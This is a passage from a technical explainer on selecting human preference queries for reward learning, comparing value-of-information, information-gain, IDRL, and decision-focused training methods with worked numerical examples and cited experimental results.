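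The method needs the best path for every reward function it considers. Wilde and colleagues prepared 200 such paths in advance for the driving tasks, but this would be impractical for a policy that takes days to train. The score also compares the two policies only with each other. If a third policy is a good compromise between them, the method can select a question that would leave the developer using that third policy whichever way it is answered.

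### A changed policy is not always a better one

Another approach is to measure how far an answer would move the policy. In 2015, Daniel and colleagues proposed expected policy divergence, a score for robots that learn from human ratings. Its general form is

$$\text{EPD}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\, D(\pi_y, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the current policy, $\pi_y$ is the policy after answer $y$, and $D$ is a measure of the difference between them. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. The developer still needs an updated policy for each possible answer but does not have to estimate how good it is.

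That shortcut can put questions in the wrong order. For example, suppose a robot crosses a room in 20 steps, passing to the left of a table and not slowing down beside a baby's cot. One question asks which side of the table the person prefers. The answer has a 50% chance of sending the robot to the right, which would change all 20 actions but improve the return by only 0.1. The other question asks whether the robot should slow down by the cot. The answer has a 10% chance of being yes, which would change one action and improve the return by 8.

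| Question | Expected number of actions changed | Expected gain in return |
|---|---|---|
| Which side of the table? | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Slow down by the cot? | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 |

Counting changed actions makes the question about the table look 100 times more important, although the question about the cot is worth 16 times as much. A further drawback of the Kullback-Leibler divergence is that it is infinite when each policy always takes a single action and the two differ, however little the difference matters.

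A policy can also change for the worse, for example when a developer trusts a labeller who is only guessing. A score based on policy change would still be high for that labeller's answers.

Policy change is still useful for ruling out questions, but only when the expected change is zero. A developer who also discarded questions with a small expected change would lose the question about the cot.

### Deciding which differences in behaviour matter

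Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the developer define which differences matter. They start with a measure $f(r, r')$ of how closely two reward functions agree about behaviour, then choose the question with the highest expected agreement after the answer:

$$\sum_y p(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{r,\,r'}\left[f(r, r') \mid y\right]$$

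The average is over pairs of reward functions drawn from the posterior after answer $y$. If all the reward functions that remain plausible lead to the same behaviour, further questions have no value, even if the functions' parameters are very different. The method draws one sample of reward functions from the current posterior and reuses it for every possible answer, giving more weight to pairs that make that answer likely.

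Ellis and colleagues tested three measures of agreement between reward functions. The first is whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and the second is whether they give similar probabilities to a set of possible behaviours. The third, EPIC distance, ignores certain differences between reward functions that cannot affect which policy is best. The main practical advantage of these measures over maximum regret is that developers don't have to train a policy for each reward function.

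These scores can also reflect where the developer plans to use the reward function. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned where a person wanted a spoon, and the researchers then tested the learned reward on a different arm. In another, they learned writing preferences from comments in a veterinary forum and tested them on a philosophy forum. In both cases, choosing questions for agreement in the new setting worked better than choosing them for information gain about the reward parameters. In the writing task, however, questions chosen to match predicted answers eventually led to better agreement about the probabilities of behaviours than questions chosen for that purpose.

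These experiments used simulated answers and measured agreement between reward functions, so they do not show how much a trained policy would have improved. They also did not compare the method with maximum regret. Ellis and colleagues left extending the method to large neural networks for future work.

The value of asking about the pear depends on the measure. If the developer checks agreement only on the two best routes, the pear is irrelevant. If the developer also checks routes that a future robot might take, reward functions that disagree about the pear no longer count as equivalent, so a question about it can score well. But checking more routes also brings back questions that have no effect on the current policy, and the developer has to think of those routes in advance.

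### Choosing between the worst case and the average

The main advantage of minimax regret is that it needs no probabilities. If the true reward function is in the feasible set, the loss cannot exceed the calculated limit. The method is useful when a developer can set reliable ranges for the rewards but has little basis for judging which values are likely, or when even a rare large loss is unacceptable.

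The limit depends on correct answers. Suppose a reward is 6, but a person mistakenly says it is below 5. The feasible set then excludes the true reward function, and later correct answers about other rewards will not bring it back. Minimax regret may then fall to zero for a policy that is not optimal. With a posterior, the same mistake lowers the probability of the true value, but later answers can raise it again.

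A worst-case score can also give a high value to ruling out something very unlikely. In the example of policies A and B, suppose H1 has a probability of 0.99. The expected regret of choosing A is then 0.05, so a perfect answer is worth 0.05. Minimax regret is still 2.5, and a perfect answer would reduce it to zero. If a question is worth asking only when it reduces regret by more than 1, a developer using expected value would choose A without asking, while one trying to limit the worst loss would ask.

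A worst-case score can undervalue a question because it depends only on the least helpful answer. A question that is 99% likely to resolve the uncertainty scores zero if the remaining answer would leave the maximum loss unchanged. An expected-value score would include the question's likely benefit.

Expected-value scores can also mislead, because an overconfident posterior can make a useful question look worthless. Viappiani and Boutilier favour neither approach. For ordinary preference labels, which are noisy and cost money, expected value is the better basis for choosing questions. A worst-case calculation over a wide range of rewards can then show how much the developer could lose if the probabilities are wrong.

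## Scoring questions by information about the best policy

Calculating EVOI takes a lot of computation because it requires finding the best policy after every possible answer. A developer can instead measure how much an answer would reveal, in bits, about something they want to know. This approach comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing which experiments to run. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* credits the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 described how to compare experiments by the information they provide when the only purpose is to gain knowledge. A developer who collects labels to train a policy has a narrower purpose, so they must also decide what the information should be about.

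### Measuring what an answer reveals

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define expected information gain as the average amount by which an answer reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that everyone already knows has none. For a query $q$ with answer $y$ and an unknown quantity $\theta$, there are two equivalent formulas:

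$$\text{EIG}_\theta(q) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_y\,H[\theta\mid y] = H[y] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,H[y\mid\theta]$$

The second is often easier to calculate, because a comparison has only two possible answers while a reward function may have thousands of parameters. It is the total uncertainty about the answer minus the part that comes from the labeller's inconsistency, which would remain even if $\theta$ were known.

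In the earlier example with policies A and B, hypothesis H1 had a probability of 0.6 and the labeller was right 80% of the time. The answer has an entropy of 0.99 bits, of which 0.72 bits come from the labeller's mistakes, so the expected information gain is 0.27 bits. If the labeller is right 60% of the time, the gain falls to 0.03 bits, while the EVOI falls to zero.

Rainforth and colleagues point out that $\theta$ need not be a parameter of the model. A developer can calculate the gain for almost any quantity, as long as they can simulate it together with the answers. The quantity can be the output of an algorithm, such as the policy that training produces from a given reward function.

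### From every parameter to the choice of policy

The broadest common target for information gain is the full set of reward parameters. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, recommends comparisons where the model is uncertain but a person can give a clear answer. For example, a reward model may give each side of a comparison a 50% chance because the two clips are equally good and every plausible reward function predicts 50%. An answer then gives no information about the reward. If instead half of the plausible reward functions predict 95% and half predict 5%, the model still gives each side a 50% chance, but an answer gives 0.71 bits.

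D-optimal design is a cheaper alternative. It approximates the posterior with a normal distribution and picks the query that shrinks the volume of that distribution the most. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the score of a comparison is

$$\log\left(1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top \Sigma\, x\right)$$

where $x$ is the difference between the two responses' features, $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights, which records how uncertain they are and how their errors are related. Half of this score is approximately the information gain. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even comparison and about 0.05 for one with a 95% favourite, since an answer that everyone expects gives little information. Repeating a comparison gives a lower score because the first answer has already reduced $\Sigma$ in that direction.

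Rainforth and colleagues criticise such criteria because they depend on the true parameters, which are unknown, so the developer must use a current guess instead. Liu and colleagues add that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for reward models built on deep networks.

Information about all the parameters can also be irrelevant. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that this target takes no account of the inputs on which people will use the model. They instead measure how much a label $y$ for input $x$ would reveal about the label $y_*$ of another input $x_*$, drawn from those that matter to the developer:

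$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\left[I(y;\,y_*)\right]$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the expected information gain about one quantity from observing another. Across a range of datasets and models, this criterion led to better predictions than selecting by information about the parameters. A developer could draw the target inputs from the states that good policies visit. In the food-collecting gridworld, this would rule out a question about the pear but not one about the cherry, which every good policy collects. Ellis and colleagues proposed measures of agreement between reward functions, which also fall somewhere between parameters and policies.

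A developer who wants to rule out the cherry too can choose questions by how much information they give about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues rejected this target because it requires computing a probability for every possible policy, which is usually intractable, and because it ignores how much better the best policy is. Suppose two routes are equally likely to be the better one, by 0.1 points. An answer that identifies the better route gives 1 bit of information but raises the expected return by only 0.05 points. Identifying the better of policies A and B gives slightly less information, 0.97 bits, but raises the expected return by 2.0 points. Lindner and colleagues therefore chose the difference in return between policies as their target.

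### When information gain equals EVOI

Bits and value can be made to agree by changing the definition of uncertainty. Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, use a definition that goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot. Uncertainty is the expected loss from the best decision available now:

$$H_\ell = \min_a \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(r, a)\right]$$

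Here $a$ is a decision and $\ell(r,a)$ is the loss it causes if $r$ is the true reward function. The information gain is the expected fall in $H_\ell$ after an answer. If the decisions are policies and the loss is minus the return, this becomes

$$\min_\pi \mathbb{E}[-G(\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_y \min_\pi \mathbb{E}[-G(\pi)\mid y] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_y \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid y] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)]$$

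The right-hand side is EVOI. Using regret as the loss gives the same result. In the A and B example, the uncertainty is then the expected regret of choosing A, which is 2.0. An 80% reliable answer lowers it to 1.0, so the gain is 1.0, the same as the EVOI.

Ordinary entropy is the special case in which the decision is to state a probability for each possible reward function, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Choosing questions by their information about the whole reward function is therefore the best one-step rule when the final task is to report beliefs about rewards, but a developer who must choose a policy needs a different loss.

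Neiswanger and colleagues developed their framework for Bayesian optimization, which seeks the best input to a function when each evaluation takes substantial resources. They showed that several established rules in that field differ only in the decision and the loss they assume. However, the framework does not reduce the large amount of computation needed for policies.

### How IDRL chooses a question

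Lindner and colleagues avoid that cost with a method called Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL). It trains a few policies in advance and then gathers information about the differences between them, in a cycle of four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidate policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference in return is most uncertain.
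3. Choose the query whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
4. Put the query to a person and update the posterior.

Step 1 uses a form of Thompson sampling. How often a policy appears among the candidates roughly matches its probability of being the best one under current beliefs, so the method uses few queries on clearly bad policies. Step 2 directs the method towards large differences. Step 3 could not do this alone, because the number of bits an answer gives about a difference does not depend on the units of reward. After the last query, the method trains the final policy on the average reward function.

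Steps 2 and 3 are simple if the reward model is a Gaussian process, which gives the rewards of any set of states a joint normal distribution. Let $v$ list the differences between how often $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ visit each state, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of those states' rewards. The difference in return then has a normal distribution with variance

$$\text{Var}\left[G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)\right] = v^\top \Sigma\, v$$

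The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance, so step 2 picks the pair with the largest variance and step 3 picks the query that leaves the smallest. If an answer is a sum of rewards with weights $c$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, it reduces the variance by

$$\frac{(v^\top \Sigma\, c)^2}{c^\top \Sigma\, c + \sigma_n^2}$$

The numerator is the squared covariance between the answer and the difference in return, and the denominator is the variance of the answer.

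For example, two delivery routes both pass a depot, but only the first passes a school and only the second passes a market. Each place has an unknown reward with variance 4, the rewards are unrelated, and the noise in each answer has variance 1. The difference in return between the routes has variance 4 + 4 = 8. Rating the school reduces this variance by 4²/5 = 3.2, and rating the depot does not reduce it. The best question is how much better the school is than the market, and its answer reduces the variance by 8²/9 ≈ 7.1. If the depot and school rewards had a correlation of 0.5, a rating of the depot would be indirect evidence about the school and would reduce the variance by 2²/5 = 0.8.

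None of these figures depends on the person's answer. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that in this kind of model, the variance that remains after an observation is the same whatever the observed value. IDRL therefore does not need to simulate answers or train a policy for each one. Real comparisons give a choice instead of a measurement, so Lindner and colleagues treat them as noisy measurements of the difference in reward.

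The main difference from EVOI is that the variance does not show which policy is ahead. Suppose two of three candidate policies have equal expected returns, and the difference between their returns has a standard deviation of 5. The third policy is expected to return 30 less than the first, and that difference has a standard deviation of 20. IDRL would choose a question about the third policy because the difference between its return and the others' is more uncertain. But the third policy has only a 7% chance of beating the first, and learning the exact difference between the third and the first would be worth about 0.6. Learning the difference between the two leaders would be worth about 2.0. Thompson sampling reduces this problem because a policy with so little chance of being best will usually not be among the five candidates.

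### What IDRL achieved on simulated robots

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated answers. In one small environment, a chain of 20 states, the robot moves forward through the first ten whatever it does, so questions about the later states are more useful. In another, the robot chooses between two paths, and the path with the highest single reward has the lower average reward. IDRL found better policies with fewer queries in both environments and in random gridworlds, although its reward model usually had a larger average error across all states than the other methods' models. IDRL also beat the alternatives in a driving task, including maximum regret, but its lead over information gain about the reward was small.

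The gains were much larger in a corridor of 13 cells, where a robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The simulated expert rated short clips of behaviour. Lindner and colleagues measured the regret of the trained policies after 20 ratings, using two robot bodies called Swimmer and Ant:

| Method | Regret in Swimmer-Corridor | Regret in Ant-Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
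| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing ratings for their information about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. Both methods spread their ratings along the whole corridor, whereas IDRL began with clips near the starting position and moved to other regions as the policy improved.

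However, IDRL took about 40 hours, while the other methods took two to three. Updating the candidate policies only once cut this to about 20 hours for Swimmer and 10 for Ant, and IDRL still produced better results than the other methods.

For a larger test, Lindner and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and used 1,400 comparisons of clips in each of eight standard robot tasks. On average, IDRL learned good policies faster than random sampling or information gain about the reward. It did clearly better on the Hopper task, about the same on Walker2d, and worse than random sampling on HalfCheetah, even though Lindner and colleagues had tuned the settings only on HalfCheetah. IDRL also had more clips to choose from because its candidate policies supplied some. Removing those clips usually made the results worse but improved them on the Swimmer task. Lindner and colleagues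 suspect that much of the variation came from which clips were available for comparison.

IDRL trained three candidate policies alongside the main one, which raised the running time from about 20 hours to about 80 on a single graphics processor. Contractors in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per query, so 1,400 comparisons would take less than two hours. Adding 60 hours of computing to save part of that time makes little sense for judgements that anyone can make, but it could be worthwhile if every label required a doctor or an engineer.

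### Approximating the posterior

Information-based scores are only as accurate as the posterior they are computed from, and exact posteriors are available only for simple models. The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of queries, so ten times as many queries take about 1,000 times as much computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) compares a Gaussian process with a neural network on a ten-dimensional test problem. The Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the network completed all 4,000.

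Their network used a last-layer Laplace approximation. The developer trains the network as usual, then treats everything except the final layer as fixed. The curvature of the training loss shows how far the final layer's parameters could move before the model fits the labels noticeably worse. The approximation uses this curvature to set the spread of a normal distribution centred on the trained values. Cercola and colleagues' language reward model has about 512 parameters in its final layer, so the curvature matrix has about 260,000 entries. A matrix covering every parameter of a billion-parameter model would have $10^{18}$ entries.

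Lindner and colleagues used the same approximation in their larger experiments because it produces a normal distribution, so the same variance formulas apply. Its weakness is that it treats the features from the earlier layers as certain. If the network has not learned a feature that people care about, the posterior does not show that it is missing.

An ensemble, such as the one Christiano and colleagues used, is simpler, but each additional sample requires another network, so researchers often train only about five.

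Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid training many networks by tracking uncertainty along a small number of directions in parameter space. They train one network on a small initial set of labels and record how its parameters change. They extract 200 main directions from this record and then let the network vary only along those. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter updates a normal distribution over the 200 coordinates without going back to earlier labels. The developer can then draw as many reward models from this distribution as needed to compute the scores.

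Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each. On average, it predicted new preferences at least as well as an ensemble and three other approximations, and it ran about five times faster than the ensemble. Of the rules they compared for choosing queries, only information gain about the parameters did at least as well as random selection with all five approximations. The final policies were about equally good whichever approximation they used. Most were already close to policies trained on the true reward, so better reward predictions had little room to help. Zhou and Biyik do not know whether the method will work for reward models as large as modern language models.

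### How poor calibration misdirects queries

A posterior is well calibrated if events that it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Overconfidence makes useful questions score too low on information-based measures, just as it does on EVOI. In the delivery example, suppose the variance of the school's reward should be 4 but the approximation gives 0.25. A rating of the school then appears to reduce the variance of the difference in return by 0.05 instead of 3.2.

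Overconfidence also makes the candidate policies too similar, because they come from similar reward functions. If the best policy is not among them, IDRL will not choose questions to distinguish it from the others. Underconfidence wastes queries on rewards that earlier labels have settled.

Calibration tests usually check single comparisons, but a return is the sum of many rewards. Suppose one policy visits 100 states that another avoids, and each reward estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The total error has a standard deviation of 10 if the errors are uncorrelated and 100 if they are perfectly correlated. A test that checks one state at a time cannot distinguish these cases. In a test on one task, Zhou and Biyik's method had the lowest calibration error of the five approximations. That test used comparisons of clips, so it is weak evidence about uncertainty over whole policies.

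The posterior can also have the wrong shape. A single normal distribution cannot represent two groups of people with opposite preferences. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of annotators, none of the approximations predicted those labels well. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that a simple heuristic may be better than information gain if the developer cannot build an accurate model.

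### Asking which side people prefer

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun also focus on a decision instead of overall uncertainty, but the decision is which of two responses people prefer. They criticise D-optimal design and similar criteria for using only the width of a confidence interval, not its location.

For instance, the estimated difference in reward between two responses might be 3, with a margin of error of 2. The interval from 1 to 5 is wide but entirely above zero, so the first response is almost certainly better. For another pair, the estimate is 0.2 with a margin of 0.5. This interval is narrower but includes zero, so either response could be better. Zhao and Jun score each pair by its remaining uncertainty, the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so their rule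 selects the second pair for feedback, whereas a rule based on interval width would select the first.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels. In a simplified problem with $d$ unrelated pairs, the reward difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. A width-based rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them to find the preferred side of every pair. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$, because it stops selecting the easy pairs. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is roughly 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

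Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a scoring layer on top of it. Their rule led to more accurate predictions of new preferences than five alternatives, including D-optimal design. They then used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. Their rule did better on average than every alternative, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

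The rule weights every mistake equally, however close the two responses are. In terms of decision-based entropy, it corresponds to a loss of 1 for every pair in the wrong order. When two responses differ by 0.1, finding out which is better takes on the order of 100 labels, but choosing the worse one loses only 0.1 each time the choice arises. An EVOI calculation would give these near-ties less weight.

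Zhao and Jun consider every pair because, they argue, a reward model should describe the relative quality of all the responses. Earlier studies of comparison selection measured how much worse a reward model's top choice could be than the best available response. Zhao and Jun object that this measure depends only on the worst prompt and ignores the rest of the ranking. If people prefer response 1 to response 2 and response 2 to response 3, a reward model that ranks response 1 first gets a perfect score even if it reverses the other two.

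The importance of ranking the worse responses correctly depends on how the developer uses the reward model. A system that always generates the same three responses and returns the top one works just as well if the reward model misranks the other two. But during reinforcement learning, the policy may rarely produce the best response, and then the scores of the other two determine what it learns. This is a good reason to ask about responses that the policy is likely to produce during training, but not to give every pair equal weight.

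The choice of evaluation measure can also change which method appears to work best. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) evaluates methods by how well they predict new preferences. It rejects the regret of a trained policy as a measure because it studies how to learn rewards, not how to optimise them. By that standard, IDRL's larger reward errors would count against it even where its policies are better. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's quality affects the language model trained on it, and suggest developing a criterion that directly targets the final result.

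## Training the reward model on the cost of its decision errors

A developer who chooses labels for their effect on the policy can still lose some of the benefit, because the reward model is usually fitted only to predict those labels accurately. Decision-focused learning instead trains a predictor to reduce the loss caused by decisions based on its predictions.

Suppose two responses have true rewards of 5 and 4, and a system returns the one that its reward model scores higher. Two reward models make these predictions:

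| Predicted rewards | Squared error | Response returned | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 3 | 3² + 1² = 10 | First | 0 |
| 4.4 and 4.6 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 | Second | 1 |

The second model's squared error is about 14 times smaller, but it picks the worse response. The first model overrates the better response and underrates the worse one, so its errors don't change which response it picks.

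### A loss based on the decision

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, study problems in which a model predicts costs and an optimizer then finds the cheapest decision, such as the fastest route given predicted travel times. Their "smart predict, then optimize" (SPO) loss is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the lowest true cost available. With rewards instead of costs, it is

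$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat r, r) = \max_{w \in S} r^\top w - r^\top w^*(\hat r)$$

Here $r$ and $\hat r$ are the true and predicted rewards, $S$ is the set of available decisions, and $w^*(\hat r)$ is the decision that looks best under the predictions. If each decision is a policy and $w$ lists how often the policy visits each state, then $r^\top w$ is the policy's return and the SPO loss is its regret. When several decisions tie under the predictions, Elmachtoub and Grigas use the one that is worst under the true rewards, which prevents a model from getting a perfect score by predicting zero for everything.

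The raw loss has no useful gradient. Let $g$ be the first response's predicted lead in the example. The loss is 1 when $g$ is negative and 0 when it is positive. Moving $g$ from −0.2 to −0.1 improves the prediction but leaves the loss at 1, so the loss gives a training algorithm no direction in which to adjust $g$. In larger problems, too, a small change in the predictions usually doesn't change the best decision.

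Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+, which is never lower than the SPO loss. In terms of rewards, it is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat r, r) = \max_{w \in S}\,(2\hat r - r)^\top w \;-\; 2\hat r^\top w^*(r) \;+\; r^\top w^*(r)$$

In the two-response example, the SPO+ loss simplifies to $\max(0,\, 1 - 2g)$. Predictions of 8 and 3 give $g = 5$ and a loss of 0, while predictions of 4.4 and 4.6 give $g = -0.2$ and a loss of 1.4. Increasing the predicted lead $g$ reduces the loss until $g$ reaches 0.5, half the true lead. SPO+ is also convex in the predictions, so it has no local minima where training could get stuck.

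With unlimited data, the predictor that minimizes the SPO+ loss also minimizes the SPO loss if the true costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) adds bounds on how much decision loss can remain when the SPO+ loss is small but not minimal.

The approach helps most when the predictor is too simple to fit the data. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with a choice between two roads whose costs follow curves, while the predictions are limited to straight lines. Lines fitted by least squares stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the road with the lower predicted cost is the wrong one over a range of conditions. Lines fitted to the SPO loss are far from the data but cross in the right place, so the road with the lower predicted cost is always the right one. A large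 neural reward model can fit the true rewards more closely, so it may gain less.

### The price of training through a decision

Each SPO+ training step has to find the best decision for a new set of rewards. This takes a fraction of a second when the decision is a route, but a whole training run when it is a policy. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) solves the optimization problem once and reuses information from that solution for many training steps.

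Another option is to make every stage between prediction and outcome differentiable, so that an algorithm can trace how each parameter affects the result. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes this for a maternal and child health programme trying to get more people to listen to its messages. A model predicts how each person's listening will change, a formula turns the predictions into priority scores, and the scores determine a policy. Past records give an estimate of how well that policy would have done, and training adjusts the model to raise the estimate. *DT²* (2026) points out that requiring differentiability can limit how complex the models and policies are. It instead trains a model of the environment to rank a given set of candidate policies correctly.

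Training on the cost of decision errors can also be unstable. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, add the gradient of ordinary prediction error to the decision gradient and reduce the prediction gradient's influence as training continues. On three optimization problems, this lowered regret and made training steadier.

A more basic problem with human feedback is that SPO and SPO+ both use the true rewards to evaluate a decision, but someone who prefers one response to another reveals only which reward is higher. A developer who collects comparisons therefore has to estimate the rewards, and errors in those estimates carry over into the loss.

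### Labelling the cases close to a tie

Liu, Grigas and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization*, use the same framework to select labels. They request a label when a small change in the prediction could change the decision. Their measure is the distance to degeneracy, which is how far the predictions would have to move before another decision tied for best:

$$\nu(\hat r) = \min_{v \neq w^*(\hat r)} \frac{\hat r^\top\left(w^*(\hat r) - v\right)}{\lVert w^*(\hat r) - v \rVert}$$

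The numerator is the best decision's predicted lead over an alternative $v$, and the denominator converts that lead into a distance from a tie. In the two-response example, predictions of 8 and 3 are 5/√2 ≈ 3.5 away from a tie, and predictions of 4.4 and 4.6 are only 0.14 away. If the predictions are closer to the true rewards than to a tie, the decision must be correct. The first pair is 3.2 from the true rewards, so it passes this test despite its large squared error. The second pair is 0.85 from the true rewards, so it fails the test.

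The algorithm has three steps:

1. Label an initial set of cases and fit a predictor.
2. For each new case, compute the distance to a tie and request a label only if it is below a threshold.
3. At the end of each batch, refit the predictor, lower the threshold and double the size of the next batch.

The number of labels depends on how often the best predictor comes close to a tie. Suppose the share of cases within a distance $b$ of a tie is at most proportional to $b^\kappa$. After $T$ cases, the expected number of labels grows no faster than about $T^{1-\kappa/4}$ for $\kappa$ below 4. With 10,000 cases, this bound is roughly 1,000 labels for $\kappa = 1$ and 100 for $\kappa = 2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The excess decision loss shrinks at least as fast as about $1/\sqrt{T}$. The result assumes, among other things, that a predictor with nearly optimal decisions is also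 close to an optimal predictor. Without assumptions about the data, no selection rule can guarantee a reduction in the number of labels.

The saving in labels can also require a very large supply of unlabelled cases. In one constructed problem, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach a target error with 10,225 labels, while ordinary training needs at least 19,962. But the algorithm may have to look through 268 million cases to find the ones worth labelling.

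Liu, Grigas and colleagues tested the rule on synthetic data against ordinary training with the same number of randomly chosen labels. In a small route-planning problem, where only 3% of cases came from regions near a tie, the rule reduced regret by a factor of 62 after 3,000 labels. In a larger one, where 15% of cases came from such regions, it reduced regret by a factor of 1.85. In a pricing problem, it reduced regret by a factor of about 9 with SPO+ training but showed no advantage with squared-error training. They did not test other methods of choosing labels.

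Unlike EVOI, this rule ignores how bad a wrong decision would be, as Zhao and Jun's rule does. Applying it to human feedback would also be difficult, because each label in these experiments gave a value for every part of the decision, such as the cost of every road. The experiments computed the distance by listing all the possible decisions, of which there were 70 in the larger route problem. A language model has far too many possible policies to list.

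### Models that are accurate only where it matters

Reinforcement learning has a similar idea for models of the environment. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model that is useful for planning, even if it is wrong in other respects. Planning relies on the Bellman update, which calculates a state's value from the immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow:

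$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\right]$$

Here $p$ gives the probability of each next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions $v$.

For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and their values are 6 and 2. A model that always predicts a third state with a value of 4 is wrong about what will happen but gives the same update. If the first value rises to 10, the average becomes 6 and the model is no longer equivalent. A model can also assign any reward to an action that none of the chosen policies takes, such as walking to the pear in the food-collecting example. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this with classical model learning, which may involve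 learning details irrelevant to the task. Grimm argues that the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a system that learned to play board games without being given the rules.

For reward models, the closest counterpart is a two-level problem with policy training inside it. *PARL* (2023) writes it in roughly this form:

$$\max_{\nu}\; F(\nu, \pi_\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\nu \in \arg\max_\pi G_{r_\nu}(\pi)$$

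The lower level finds the best policy $\pi_\nu$ for a reward model with parameters $\nu$. The upper level evaluates the reward model using $F$, a measure of how that policy behaves. In the human-feedback version from *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024), the upper level compares the reward model's predicted preferences with people's actual preferences about behaviour sampled from the policy.

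Changing the reward model therefore changes both its predictions and the behaviour on which people judge those predictions. Ordinary fitting ignores the second effect. If the reward model overrates a behaviour, the policy will produce it more often, which gives people a chance to correct the error. But the policy will rarely produce a behaviour that the reward model underrates, so that error can persist.

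Solving the two levels exactly requires knowing how the best policy would respond to every small change in the reward model. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) identifies the lower-level constraint as the main technical difficulty and replaces it with a penalty. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) alternates between improving the policy with the reward model fixed and updating the reward model. In practice, this alternation looks much like the feedback loop Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

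### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra use the term objective mismatch for the gap between what developers optimize at each stage of RLHF and what they want from the final system. The term comes from research on agents that learn a model of their environment, where the most accurate model may not produce the most reward. In RLHF, developers train the reward model to predict labels and the policy to get a high score from the reward model, then evaluate the final system on something else. Reward models often reach only 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out preferences. The paper presents an argument without experiments of its own, but others have since measured the gap.

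Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on copies of a dataset with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured what share of the gain from training on the true reward a policy achieved when trained on the substitute. The rank correlation between the substitute's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses, and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Accuracy was a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

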